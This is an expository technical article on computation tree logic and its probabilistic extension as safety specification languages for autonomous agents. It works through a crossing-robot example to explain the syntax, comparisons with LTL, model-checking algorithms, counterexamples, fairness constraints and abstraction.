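# Computation tree logic and probabilistic computation tree logic as safety specification languages for autonomous agents

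## The models and logics involved

Computation tree logic (CTL) and probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) are formal languages for writing requirements on systems that move from state to state in discrete steps. An engineer uses CTL to state what must hold on all, or on some, of the system's possible futures. PCTL lets the engineer set bounds on probabilities, for example by requiring that a robot reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.99. Researchers developed both logics for ordinary computer systems and now also apply them to autonomous agents, which here means robots, learned controllers and programs that choose their own next action.

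A model checker is a program that takes a formula and a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its environment, and decides whether the model satisfies the formula. It does not examine the robot itself, so anyone who relies on its result still has to determine whether the formula expresses what people wanted and whether the model resembles the robot.

### States, labels and paths

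The simplest model is a transition system, which consists of a finite set of states and the possible steps between them. Each state is labeled with the yes-or-no facts that hold in it, such as "collision". These labels are also called atomic propositions.

A delivery robot that has to cross a road can be modelled with four states: "waiting" at the kerb, "crossing" the road, "arrived" at the far side, and "collision". From waiting, the robot can step to waiting again or to crossing. From crossing, it can step to arrived, to collision, or back to waiting if it returns to the kerb. Arrived and collision are final. Because the theory works with runs that never end, each final state has a step back to itself, so the robot stays there forever.

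In this small model, each state has one label, its own name. In a larger model, many states would share the label "collision", one state for each place and way the robot could be hit. Formulas refer to states only through their labels. The crossing robot's model has no label for a near miss, so nobody can write a requirement about near misses until someone adds one.

A path is an infinite sequence of states that the system can run through. One path for the robot is waiting, waiting, crossing, and then arrived forever. Another is waiting, crossing, and then collision forever. In a third, the robot stays in the waiting state forever.

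All the paths that start in waiting, merged for as long as they agree, form the tree that "computation tree logic" is named after. It has two branches after one step, five after two and nine after three, and it keeps growing, but the transition system that generates it has only four states. An automatic check is possible because this system is small and finite. Logics that describe the tree are called branching-time logics. The best-known alternative, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes single paths, and a system satisfies an LTL formula when all of its paths do.

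A safety property, one of the two basic kinds of requirement on paths, requires that something bad never happens, and any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. For example, "the robot never collides" is a safety property because a path that starts with the states waiting, crossing, collision violates it, whatever comes afterwards. It is also an invariant, a safety property requiring that some fact hold in every reachable state, so a checker can test it by examining states one at a time. Other safety properties depend on history. A violation of "the robot never goes before it has waited two steps" can also be detected in finite time, but not from the crossing state alone, because that state does not show whether the robot waited.

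A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. For example, "the robot eventually arrives" is false on a path where the robot waits at the kerb forever, but no finite part of that path proves it false, because the robot could still cross and arrive later.

This technical sense of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one. The requirement that a care robot eventually calls for help when a patient falls is a liveness property, even though the patient's safety depends on it. Adding a deadline, such as "within ten steps", makes it a safety property, because ten steps without a call after a fall prove a violation. A specification needs both kinds of property, since a robot that stays still forever violates no collision requirement but is useless.

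### Choice and chance

A bare transition system specifies which steps are possible but not how likely each one is. For example, it can include steps from crossing to collision and from crossing to arrived, but it contains no information about which happens more often.

A Markov chain supplies that information. It is a transition system in which every step has a fixed probability and nothing is left to choice, so the probabilities of the steps out of any state add up to 1. Teaching slides from PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, show the same small process of trying, succeeding and failing both as a transition system without probabilities and as a Markov chain with a probability on every arrow.

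Neither model quite fits an agent. The robot decides whether to go, but it does not decide whether a car brakes. A Markov decision process (MDP) has room for both: an action is chosen in each state, and the next state is then drawn at random. Formally, an MDP consists of a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a labelling, and a function δ. For a state s and an action a available in s, δ(s, a) is a probability distribution over next states. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, require at least one available action in every state, so that no run gets stuck. (Hence the loops on the robot's two final states.)

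Here is the crossing robot as an MDP. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| State | Action | Next state, with its probability |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | hold | waiting 1 |
| waiting | go | crossing 1 |
| crossing | continue | arrived 0.98; collision 0.002; waiting 0.018 |
| arrived | stay | arrived 1 |
| collision | stay | collision 1 |

Only waiting offers a real choice. The other states have one action each, and only crossing involves real chance.

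*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) uses choice to model the decisions of a robot's controller, and probability to model uncertainty about the environment caused by people walking about, noisy sensors, unreliable communication and faulty hardware. Its example is a robot on a grid of six squares. In one square, the robot can choose to head east, and it moves there with probability 0.6 or stays where it is with probability 0.4.

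But modellers use choice for other things too. Forejt and colleagues list an environment whose behaviour nobody knows, the different orders in which parallel components may act, and parts of a system that the modeller left open or found too complex to describe. The same construction can therefore represent an agent's freedom or the modeller's ignorance, and engineers should treat these differently even though the mathematics is identical. An engineer may pick the best of the robot's own choices, since the engineer can program the robot to make them. If a choice represents what other drivers might do, the engineer has to plan for the worst. The table above doesn't show what each choice represents, so the modeller has to record it.

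A policy is a rule for choosing actions in an MDP. Some communities call it a strategy, scheduler or adversary. In general, a policy takes the whole history so far and returns a probability for each available action. The crossing robot's standard policy is much simpler because it depends only on the current state, which makes it memoryless. It is also randomised: whenever the robot is waiting, it goes with probability 0.5 and holds with probability 0.5.

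Forejt and colleagues describe a machine that can attempt a task in a safe way (succeeding with probability 0.3, otherwise restarting) or in a risky way (succeeding with probability 0.5, otherwise failing). One of their policies takes the risky way with probability 0.4 on the first attempt and the safe way on every later attempt, so it needs memory to record whether the first attempt is over. The policy fails on the first attempt with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and cannot fail after that.

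Fix a policy, and no choice remains: the MDP has become a Markov chain. For a memoryless policy the conversion is a weighted average. To get the probability of stepping from s to t, multiply the probability that the policy picks each action by the probability that this action leads to t, and add the products up. From waiting to waiting that is 0.5 × 1 for holding plus 0.5 × 0 for going, or 0.5. The standard policy produces this chain, in which each row gives the current state and each column the next:

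| From \ to | waiting | crossing | arrived | collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| crossing | 0.018 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| arrived | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| collision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A policy with memory also yields a Markov chain, but a larger one, because its states must record the policy's memory. A Markov chain is an MDP with exactly one action in each state (Baier, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2018, *Model Checking Probabilistic Systems*), so methods for MDPs also apply to Markov chains.

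In a chain, the probability of a finite stretch of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The sequence "waiting, crossing, arrived" has probability 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, and "waiting, crossing, collision" has probability 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001. The tree had five branches after two steps, and the other three have probabilities 0.25 (waiting throughout), 0.25 (waiting, then crossing) and 0.009 (a crossing broken off). The five probabilities sum to 1.

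The probability that the robot is still waiting at the kerb after n steps is 0.5 to the power n, which is about 0.001 after ten steps and approaches zero as n grows. The single infinite path on which it waits forever thus has probability zero. The theory therefore assigns probabilities to sets of paths. The set of all infinite paths that share a finite beginning has the probability of that beginning, and the probabilities of more complicated sets follow from these.

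The path on which the robot waits forever has probability 0, but it is still in the tree. The CTL property "on every path the robot eventually leaves the kerb" is therefore false, while the PCTL property "with probability 1 the robot eventually leaves the kerb" is true of the same model.

### Where CTL and PCTL came from

CTL comes from work on concurrent programs, whose parts run at the same time and must not interfere with each other. Clarke and Emerson (1981), in *Design and Synthesis of Synchronization Skeletons Using Branching Time Temporal Logic*, wanted to derive the coordinating part of such a program automatically from a temporal-logic specification. They also described an algorithm for checking an existing finite-state program against a formula, and had an experimental version running on a DEC 11/70 at Harvard. They thought network protocols would be a good first use, because programmers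 already coded many of them as finite state machines.

In *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time*, Emerson and Halpern (1985) describe computation tree logic (CTL) as an earlier branching-time logic, UB, with one added operator, "until", which expresses requirements such as "the robot stays at the kerb until the road is clear". The algorithm for checking systems against CTL specifications turned out to matter at least as much as the logic. In *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla presented an efficient version and argued that it could replace handwritten proofs for many finite-state systems.

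Model checking first dealt with yes-or-no questions about which runs exist, and probabilities came later. Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published PCTL in 1994 to express soft deadlines. A hard deadline allows no exception, while a soft one must be met with a stated probability, which is often all that a system with an unreliable network can guarantee. PCTL keeps the general shape of CTL but replaces "on all paths" and "on some path" with bounds on probability. Hansson and Jonsson interpreted it over Markov chains, which cannot represent choice. In 1995 Andrea Bianco and Luca de Alfaro extended it to models that mix choice with chance, and gave algorithms that run in time polynomial in the size of the system. Agents need this extension because an agent's model usually includes choice until somebody fixes the policy.

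The two tasks from 1981, building a program from a formula and checking a finished program, have close counterparts in probabilistic work on autonomy. Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish synthesis, searching for one policy under which an MDP meets a requirement, from verification, checking whether the MDP meets it under every policy.

### Why an agent raises the question of which logic to use

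For a fixed program on reliable hardware, it is often enough to require that something never happens. This is harder for an autonomous agent because it chooses among actions, perhaps by a rule that nobody wrote by hand, and its actions have uncertain effects. A requirement on the agent may therefore concern what is possible or what is likely, and the same English sentence can often be read either way.

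If "the robot must not collide" means that no collision is possible, the crossing robot fails, because it can reach the crossing state, and that state has a transition to collision. It would still fail if its makers cut the probability of that transition from 0.002 to 0.000002. A test that a robot passes only if its probability of collision is zero is of little use for deciding whether to accept a machine that moves among cars, so the requirement here has to be about likelihood.

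Other requirements are better left absolute. Suppose the robot's software must never issue the command to go while the pedestrian signal shows red. The designers control the software completely and can treat the signal as an input that may take either value. If the software can issue the command on red, it has a bug, and it would be odd to tolerate that bug at a rate of one in a thousand, even if somebody could measure the rate. The modeller also needs less information to check whether something is possible, because they have to know which steps exist but not how often they occur. Checking how likely it is requires every number in the table, and an error in any of them carries over into the result.

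CTL uses the same kind of branching for the robot's decisions and for chance events, whereas an MDP represents them separately. This limitation of CTL matters particularly for agents. "There is a path on which the robot arrives" is true of the crossing robot, but that path requires both a decision to go and a favorable random outcome. The formula does not distinguish what the robot can bring about from what might merely happen to it.

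When a model leaves the agent's choices open, a collision has no single probability until a policy is fixed. If the robot starts at the kerb and has two steps, the probability of a collision is 0 if it always holds, 0.001 under the standard policy, and 0.002 if it goes at once. A probabilistic requirement on an agent that can still choose must therefore specify whether it covers all of these policies or only one.

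## Stating safety requirements in CTL

A CTL formula describes a state by the futures that branch from it. It contains labels, the usual logical connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and pairs of capital letters such as AG and EF. The first letter is a path quantifier, either A ("on all paths from here") or E ("on some path from here"). The second is a temporal operator, which picks out positions along the path. X means the next state, F means this state or some later one, and G means this state and every later one. Another temporal operator, U ("until"), joins two conditions. So AG ¬collision means that on all paths, at every state, there is no collision.

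### Syntax and semantics

The grammar has two levels, because some formulas are true or false in a state and others are true or false of a path. Katoen (2019), in *Computation Tree Logic*, a university lecture, gives it in a few lines. With Φ for a state formula and φ for a path formula:

- Φ is one of: true, a label a, ¬Φ, Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂, Eφ, Aφ.
- φ is one of: XΦ, Φ₁ U Φ₂.

A state satisfies the formula a if it has the label a. It satisfies ¬Φ if it does not satisfy Φ, and Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ if it satisfies both Φ₁ and Φ₂. It satisfies Eφ if at least one path that starts there satisfies φ, and Aφ if every such path does. A path s₀, s₁, s₂, … satisfies XΦ if s₁ satisfies Φ. The path satisfies Φ₁ U Φ₂ if some state on it satisfies Φ₂ and every earlier state satisfies Φ₁. The state that satisfies Φ₂ may be s₀ itself, in which case Φ₁ never has to hold.

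The other operators are shorthand. EF Φ stands for E[true U Φ], and AF Φ for A[true U Φ]. AG Φ is ¬EF ¬Φ (no path leads to a state where Φ is false), and EG Φ is ¬AF ¬Φ. Many textbooks write ∀ and ∃ for A and E, and ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G.

A path formula cannot directly contain another path formula, so every temporal operator needs its own path quantifier immediately in front of it. Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, shows several formulas that break this rule and how to fix them. For the crossing robot, EX F arrived is illegal because the F has no quantifier. The writer has to choose between EX AF arrived (the robot can take a step after which arrival is inevitable) and EX EF arrived (it can take a step after which arrival is possible). At the kerb, only the second is true.

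The same rule excludes E(F depot ∧ F charger), "on some path the robot visits both the depot and the charger", but here CTL can still express the property with a longer formula, EF(depot ∧ EF charger) ∨ EF(charger ∧ EF depot). Katoen gives rules for rewriting combinations like F depot ∧ F charger and notes that allowing them would not make CTL more expressive.

These are the states of the crossing robot that satisfy some basic formulas:

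| Formula | States that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| EF arrived | waiting, crossing, arrived |
| AF arrived | arrived |
| EF collision | waiting, crossing, collision |
| EG ¬collision | waiting, crossing, arrived |
| AG ¬collision | arrived |

A model satisfies a formula when all of its initial states do. The model of the crossing robot has one initial state, waiting, so it satisfies either a given formula or its negation. With several initial states, both can fail, so a formula's failure does not imply that its negation holds. For example, if the robot may start in either waiting or arrived, EF collision fails because it is false in arrived, and ¬EF collision fails because it is false in waiting.

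### Translating requirements

AG is enough to state an invariant. The requirement that the software never command "go" on a red signal becomes AG ¬(red ∧ go). AG ¬collision fails on the crossing robot because a collision is possible. Mistakenly writing EG instead of AG changes only one letter but hides this failure. EG ¬collision requires only one collision-free path, so it is true at the kerb, where the robot can hold forever.

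Precedence means that b must not happen before a. For example, an agent must not send a payment before a person has approved it. The obvious formula, A[¬b U a], is too strong, because U requires not only that b stay false until a holds, but also that a hold at some point on every path. An agent that asks for approval, never gets it and never pays therefore violates the formula, even though it meets the precedence requirement. The same problem arises for the crossing robot with A[¬arrived U crossing], "the robot does not arrive before it has crossed". This formula is false only because of the path on which the robot holds at the kerb forever.

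Unlike U, the weak until operator W does not require a to occur. A[¬b W a] is shorthand for ¬E[(¬b ∧ ¬a) U (b ∧ ¬a)], which means that no path reaches b before a has occurred. The robot satisfies A[¬arrived W crossing]. If a is an approval that must eventually come, it is better to add AF a as a separate requirement, so that a failed check shows which of the two was violated.

Neither version restricts b once a has occurred, so the agent may pay any number of times after one approval. If every payment needs its own approval, the requirement must apply again after each payment: A[¬b W a] ∧ AG(b → AX A[¬b W a]), where b marks the single step at which the agent pays. Both versions also allow a and b to hold for the first time in the same state, so they permit a model in which approval and payment happen in one step.

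A response requirement has the form AG(a → AF b), which means that whenever a holds, b eventually follows on every path. For the care robot that must call for help after a fall, the requirement is AG(fall → AF call). This formula sets no deadline, but CTL can express one. AF b is equivalent to b ∨ AX AF b (b holds now, or after any step it is still inevitable). Expanding this equivalence a fixed number of times and dropping the final AX AF b gives a bounded version. For example, b ∨ AX(b ∨ AX b) means that b holds within two steps. A ten-step deadline needs ten nested copies of AX, which is cumbersome but correct.

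The crossing robot fails even the plain liveness requirement AF arrived, because it can hold at the kerb forever, collide, or go back and forth between kerb and road forever. In the last case, the robot attempts to cross infinitely many times, each with a 98% chance of success, but this still counts as a path in CTL like any other.

Recoverability concerns what remains possible, whereas the requirements above concern what happens on every path. *Formal Specification* (Tripakis, 2019) gives the example "it is possible to recover from any fault". For an agent, the most important case is probably that it can still be stopped. In CTL this is AG EF stopped, which means that at every state on every path, some path leads to a state labelled "stopped". Both quantifiers are necessary because, as Randour explains in *Computation tree logic*, a formula with a single "for all paths" at the front would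 require every path to keep returning to the desired state, when the requirement is only that returning stays possible.

AG EF arrived fails on the crossing robot because no step leads out of collision. AG(¬collision → EF arrived) holds because the implication is true in every reachable state. There is a path to arrived from waiting and from crossing, the robot is already there in arrived, and the condition before the arrow is false in collision.

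The model has no label "stopped", so whether AG EF stopped holds depends on which states the modeller gives that label. If only waiting and arrived have it, the formula fails because of collision. If collision has it too, since the robot is no longer moving, the formula holds, though hardly in the intended sense.

EF stopped is also true wherever a stop could happen, whatever causes it and however long it takes. A robot that stops only when its battery runs out satisfies AG EF stopped. It also satisfies AG(button → AF stopped), because the battery always runs out eventually. An engineer who wants the stop button to work needs a deadline, as in AG(button → AX stopped). AG EF stopped is still worth checking, because it rules out states from which no stop is possible.

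### CTL compared with LTL

LTL uses the same temporal operators but needs no path quantifiers, since its formulas always apply to all paths. Many requirements can be stated in either logic. Katoen credits *Expressibility results for linear-time and branching-time logics* (Clarke and Draghicescu, 1989) with the result that if a CTL formula has an equivalent in LTL, deleting its path quantifiers produces one. AG ¬collision becomes G ¬collision, and AG(fall → AF call) becomes G(fall → F call), and neither changes meaning. But AG EF stopped becomes GF stopped, which requires the system to stop again and again on every path. A robot that could stop at any moment but never does satisfies AG EF stopped and violates GF stopped, so no LTL formula expresses recoverability.

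One can also prove directly that no LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF stopped, and Katoen gives the proof in general form. The proof here uses a machine with two states, running and stopped. From running it can step to running again or to stopped, and stopped is final. Started in running, the machine satisfies AG EF stopped. Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent to AG EF stopped. Then every path of the machine satisfies φ, including the one on which it runs forever. If the step from running to stopped is deleted, that path is the only one left, so the modified machine also satisfies φ. But the modified machine does not satisfy AG EF stopped, which contradicts the assumed equivalence.

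So an LTL requirement cannot detect the cut wire. More generally, deleting steps from a system never makes it violate an LTL formula it satisfied before, as long as every state keeps at least one next state. The same is true of universal CTL (ACTL), the part of CTL that quantifies only over all paths. A requirement that some option stay open therefore needs E, the quantifier for "some path".

Farzan illustrates the difference with two drinks machines. After payment, the first machine can still give either soda or beer. The second has a button for each drink but blocks one of them after payment. Both produce the same sequences of labels, so they satisfy the same LTL formulas. The CTL formula AG(pay → AX(EX soda ∧ EX beer)) holds only for the first machine. Similarly, a robot that commits to a route before it sets off can produce the same logs as one that keeps both routes open until the junction.

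LTL also has formulas with no CTL equivalent. One is FG p, which is true of a path if p always holds from some point on. The obvious CTL translation, AF AG p, is too strong, as a three-state example shows. A robot starts at its dock. At each step it can stay there or leave on one last errand, after which it returns to the dock and shuts down for good. The label "docked" holds in the first and last states but not during the errand. FG docked is true because on every path the robot either never leaves or comes back and shuts down.

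AF AG docked requires more than FG docked does, because every path must reach a state from which the robot stays docked whatever happens next. On the path where the robot never leaves, an errand remains possible at every step, so the path never reaches such a state and the formula is false. Any system that satisfies AF AG p also satisfies FG p. Slides from the University of Edinburgh include an exercise to find a system that satisfies FG p but not AF AG p. Gordon, lecturing at Cambridge on the limits of CTL, describes the LTL property as p being eventually always true "on that path", whereas AF AG p requires p to stay true on every path from the state reached.

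The right formula depends on the purpose. If the operators only want the errands to end, FG docked is enough, and AF AG docked would reject a good robot. If a technician will enter the area once the robot can no longer leave, they need AF AG docked.

The docking robot example rules out only one candidate translation. Katoen outlines the proof that every other candidate fails too. For each number n, there are two systems, one satisfying FG p and one violating it, that no CTL formula of length n or less can distinguish. A CTL formula equivalent to FG p would have some length n and would have to distinguish the two systems for that n, which is impossible. Katoen also lists a simple-looking LTL property with no CTL equivalent, F(clear ∧ X clear), which means "at some point the signal reads clear for two steps in a row".

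### Fairness and likelihood

Engineers often want to ignore paths on which something remains possible forever and yet never happens. A fairness condition is an assumption that excludes such paths. AF(arrived ∨ collision), "sooner or later the attempt is over", fails on the crossing robot only because the robot might hold forever or shuttle between kerb and road forever. In LTL the assumption can go in front of the requirement as a premise:

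((GF waiting → GF crossing) ∧ (GF crossing → GF(arrived ∨ collision))) → F(arrived ∨ collision)

The formula means that the robot finishes if two conditions hold: if it waits infinitely often, it also sets out infinitely often, and if it sets out infinitely often, it also finishes. Every path of the crossing robot satisfies the formula. The Edinburgh slides use the same construction for two processes that must each keep getting turns.

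The construction fails in CTL because the premise needs its own path quantifier. In (AG AF crossing) → AF(arrived ∨ collision), the premise concerns all paths, whereas the LTL premise concerned only the path being evaluated. The robot can wait at the kerb forever, so the premise is false, which makes the implication true. It would still be true with AF collision as its conclusion, so it doesn't show whether the robot finishes. CTL model checkers avoid this problem by accepting fairness constraints separately from the formula.

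CTL also cannot express how likely an outcome is, because whether a formula is true depends only on which steps are possible. If the robot's chances of arrival and collision were swapped, so that 98 in 100 crossings ended in a collision, every CTL formula would keep its truth value, and AG(¬collision → EF arrived) would still be true.

### Whether people can read CTL

In 2001, when CTL was the dominant temporal specification language in industry, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi argued that its dominance was a mistake. The common view was that requirements were easier to write in LTL and easier to check in CTL. Vardi said that CTL is unintuitive, hard to use, poorly suited to checking a system part by part, and a poor fit with testing. He attributed these problems to branching time itself, so he thought a better notation would not fix them.

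Swapping two operators in a CTL formula can unexpectedly change its meaning. In LTL, XF green and FX green both mean that the light is green at some later step, but in CTL, AX AF green and AF AX green differ. Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it goes left, the light is green at the next step and red ever after. If it goes right, the light is red at the next step and green from then on. AX AF green is true because the robot sees green after setting off either way. AF AX green is false because it requires every path to reach a state where green comes next whatever happens, and the left-hand path has no such state. At the junction the robot could still go right and see red, and once it has gone left, every later step is red.

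Much of what people know about an agent comes from logs of its runs, and each log records a single path. A log that contains a collision refutes AG ¬collision, but no log can refute AG EF stopped, because a log in which the robot never stops doesn't show whether it could have. Checking a requirement with an E therefore requires a model of the other paths the robot could take.

Vardi (2008) also cites experience at the chip maker Intel, where users found CTL not expressive enough and the company turned to linear-time languages. Users found plain LTL too weak as well, and Intel ended up with ForSpec, which extends LTL with regular expressions. When an industry committee set out to standardise a property language, its members argued fiercely over linear and branching time. The committee officially chose IBM's branching-time language Sugar as the base, but the resulting standard, PSL, is in essence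 an extended LTL with a branching-time part attached. In *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, Vardi (2025) calls this a political win for IBM and a technical win for Intel. He also quotes a 2009 email in which Edmund Clarke, one of CTL's two inventors, writes that he no longer wants to be considered a proponent of branching-time logic.

Vardi helped to design ForSpec, so he is not neutral. His users were also engineers checking circuits, who may have had little need to require that an option stay open. People who write requirements for an agent need to do this if they want stopping the agent to remain possible.

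The defence of branching time is older than his attack. In *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited* (1986), Emerson and Halpern re-examined Leslie Lamport's case for linear time and came to different conclusions. They also compared the expressive power of the two approaches and defined a richer logic, CTL*, that contains both CTL and LTL. An even older argument rests on the nature of the system being described, and it fits an agent that has yet to choose. In a 1958 letter quoted in Vardi's history, the teenage Saul Kripke suggested to the logician Arthur Prior that the future of an undetermined system has the form of a tree, because each possible next moment has several possible successors.

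Neither side in this dispute measured how well people read the formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports what its researchers describe as the first study of misconceptions about LTL. They tested researchers and learners in four rounds over two years, three with written surveys and one in which participants explained their reasoning aloud. The study separated three skills: translating a formula into English, translating English into a formula, and judging whether a given run satisfies a formula. The separation matters because someone can misread the symbols, or read them correctly and still be wrong about which runs they allow. The researchers found recurring misconceptions, and the talk-aloud round supported this finding.

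*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) tested people on a task closer to what a safety reviewer does, using signal temporal logic, another linear-time language. The experiment was completed by 62 adults, and the researchers also emailed formal-methods groups to recruit experts. Each participant saw a specification and the starting position of a grid-based game of capture the flag, then decided whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for the blue team. The researchers expected accuracy and confidence to rise with education and familiarity with formal methods, and to be higher when the specification was simpler or presented as something other than a raw formula, such as a decision tree.

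Both studies concern linear-time logics, so they apply to CTL only by analogy. If anything, CTL should be harder to read, since each temporal operator also requires a choice between A and E. A reviewer can test their understanding of an LTL formula on sample runs, but for AG EF stopped they need a small branching model, because two systems can share a run on which the robot never stops and still differ in whether the robot could have stopped.

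## What a CTL check computes and what it proves

A CTL model checker computes the set of states that satisfy a formula and then tests whether every initial state belongs to it. The algorithm by Clarke and colleagues starts with the shortest subformulas, labels each state with those that are true there, and works up to the whole formula. It treats each finished subformula like any other label.

### Computing the set of states

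The algorithm only has to handle three temporal combinations, EX, EU and EG, because the others reduce to them. For example, A[f U g] is equivalent to ¬E[¬g U (¬f ∧ ¬g)] ∧ ¬EG ¬g, which means that no path reaches a state where f is false before it reaches one where g is true, and no path stays forever in states where g is false.

EX f is the simplest case. The algorithm takes the states that satisfy f and collects their predecessors, the states with a step into that set.

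For the other two, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, use fixed points, which are sets that a given operation leaves unchanged. A state satisfies E[f U g] if it satisfies g, or if it satisfies f and has a step to a state that satisfies E[f U g]. This condition is circular, but a checker can solve it by starting with the empty set and adding states until nothing changes. EF collision is short for E[true U collision], and on the crossing robot the rounds go like this:

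| Round | States in the set | Reason for the addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | |
| 1 | collision | it has the label |
| 2 | collision, crossing | crossing has a step to collision |
| 3 | collision, crossing, waiting | waiting has a step to crossing |
| 4 | no change | arrived has a step only to itself |

The robot starts in waiting, so EF collision is true of the model and its negation, AG ¬collision, is false.

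The result is the least fixed point, the smallest set that meets the circular condition. The set of all four states also meets it, because arrived loops back to itself and so has a step into the set. But no path leads from arrived to a collision, and starting from the empty set keeps such states out.

EG f requires the greatest fixed point. The checker starts with all the states that satisfy f and keeps removing any that have no step to a state still in the set. For EG crossing, it starts with the crossing state alone. That state has no step to itself, so the checker removes it, leaving the set empty. No path stays on the road forever, which means AF ¬crossing ("the robot is eventually off the road") holds in every state.

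An efficient implementation checks each subformula in time proportional to the number of states plus the number of steps, so the total time is proportional to that sum times the length of the formula. The crossing robot has four states and seven steps, and E[true U collision] has length three (two operands and one operator), which gives 3 × 11 = 33 units of work. This speed depends on CTL's strict grammar. Clarke and colleagues showed that checking CTL*, which allows any LTL formula after a path quantifier, is PSPACE-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem.

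### Large state spaces

A check that runs in time linear in the size of the model can still take far too long, because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots. Ten crossing robots on the same road, with four states each, have 4¹⁰ joint states, about a million, and twenty have about a trillion. The 1986 checker handled state machines with several hundred states in seconds, and its inventors expected it to be useful up to a few thousand.

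Symbolic model checking encodes each state as the values of yes-or-no variables and describes a set of states by a condition on those variables, instead of listing the states. With two variables, the crossing robot's states could be 00 for waiting, 01 for crossing, 10 for arrived and 11 for collision. The condition "the second variable is 1" then describes the set containing crossing and collision. In a model with fifty variables, an equally short condition can describe hundreds of trillions of states. A condition on two copies of the variables, one for the current state and one for the next, can describe the model's steps.

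Checkers usually store these conditions as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which test the variables in a fixed order and merge identical parts. Equal sets have identical diagrams, so the checker can tell immediately when a round has added nothing. Burch and colleagues verified models with more than 10²⁰ states this way. However, a BDD's size depends heavily on the order of the variables, and for multiplication it grows exponentially with the width of the numbers. The basic method is still in use. *iSMC* (2026) adds an interactive proof protocol to a BDD-based checker that works through the subformulas from the bottom up.

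Bounded model checking looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps, k, by encoding the search as one large logical formula and giving it to a solver. For AG ¬collision on the crossing robot, the solver finds nothing with k = 1 and finds the path waiting, crossing, collision with k = 2. The method is good at finding short counterexamples in big models. If it finds none, this proves only that there is no violation within k steps, unless a separate argument shows that any violation would have appeared by then. A reviewer therefore needs to know k to interpret a result of "no violation found".

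### What the checker returns

When AG ¬collision fails, the checker returns the path waiting → crossing → collision. One path is enough because the failure means that EF collision is true. The counterexample to a failed AF formula is an infinite path, which the checker prints as a finite beginning followed by a loop. For the crossing robot, repeating the loop at waiting forever disproves AF arrived.

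When an EF formula fails, the checker has no counterexample path to show. Suppose an engineer building the crossing robot's model forgets the step from crossing to arrived. EF arrived is then false, and the evidence is the whole set of reachable states (waiting, crossing and collision), none of which has the label "arrived". The engineer can narrow the search for the missing step by checking milestones. EF crossing passes, and the checker can show a path for it, so the missing step must come after crossing.

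A path only partly explains why AG EF arrived fails on the original model. The checker can return the path to collision, but this path does not show why the robot cannot arrive from there. The reason is obvious in a four-state model, but in a large one it may take longer to find than the path did.

Even for a universal formula, a counterexample can require more than one path. For AF AG docked on the docking robot, it must include both the endless stay at the dock and a branch from it to the errand. Clarke, Jha, Lu and Veith proved in 2002 that every violated universal CTL formula has a tree-shaped counterexample like this one. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) shows that the result does not extend to MDPs.

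A tree explains a violation better than a single path does, but most users see only single paths, partly because trees take longer to compute and can become very large. *Rich Counter-Examples for Temporal-Epistemic Logic Model Checking* (2012) describes an extension of the model checker NuSMV that generates annotated trees, with a graphical tool for exploring them. How best to display the trees is still a research question, which *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (2026) addresses.

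### Fairness constraints

A CTL formula such as AF(arrived ∨ collision) cannot include a fairness assumption, so Clarke and colleagues redefined the path quantifiers A and E to mean "on all fair paths" and "on some fair path". The user supplies one or more fairness constraints, each a set of states, and a path is fair if it visits every one of these sets infinitely often.

The user can remove the path on which the robot waits forever by supplying the constraint ¬waiting. To evaluate the formula, the checker deletes the states arrived and collision, then searches the remaining states for a group that can all reach each other and that includes a member of every constraint set. Any such group contains an endless fair path. Here the checker finds waiting and crossing, which qualify because crossing satisfies ¬waiting. The formula still fails, but the counterexample is now a path on which the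 robot moves back and forth between kerb and road forever.

Excluding that path requires a conditional constraint: if the robot is crossing infinitely often, it must also be in arrived or collision infinitely often. The 1986 checker did not support constraints of this form, although its inventors described how to add them. With both constraints, AF(arrived ∨ collision) passes.

A badly chosen fairness constraint can hide a collision. Suppose the user writes crossing instead of ¬waiting, meaning "the robot keeps setting out". A robot that has arrived or been hit never crosses again, so no path that ends in either state is fair. On the only fair paths left, the robot shuttles forever and never collides, so AG ¬collision passes even though the robot's behavior has not changed. The user can catch this mistake by checking whether every reachable state still has a fair path leading out of it, which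 collision and arrived do not have under this constraint.

The checker assumes that a constraint holds and does not test it, even when the constraint is sensible. Clarke and colleagues checked a version of the Alternating Bit Protocol, a method for sending messages over an unreliable channel, in a model with 251 states. The protocol failed its requirements at first because the channel could lose the same message on every retry. It passed when they considered only paths that return to the initial state infinitely often. This restriction is reasonable if noise causes the losses, but not if someone is jamming the channel.

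### Which verdicts survive abstraction

Engineers often shrink a model before checking it by merging states that differ only in details they consider irrelevant. In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) give the smaller model a step from one merged state to another whenever any original state in the first has a step to any original state in the second. Every path of the original then has a counterpart in the smaller model, which may also have paths that the original lacks. They proved that if a universal CTL formula about the merged states holds in the smaller model, the corresponding formula holds in the original, because any path that broke the requirement in the original would have a counterpart that broke it in the smaller model.

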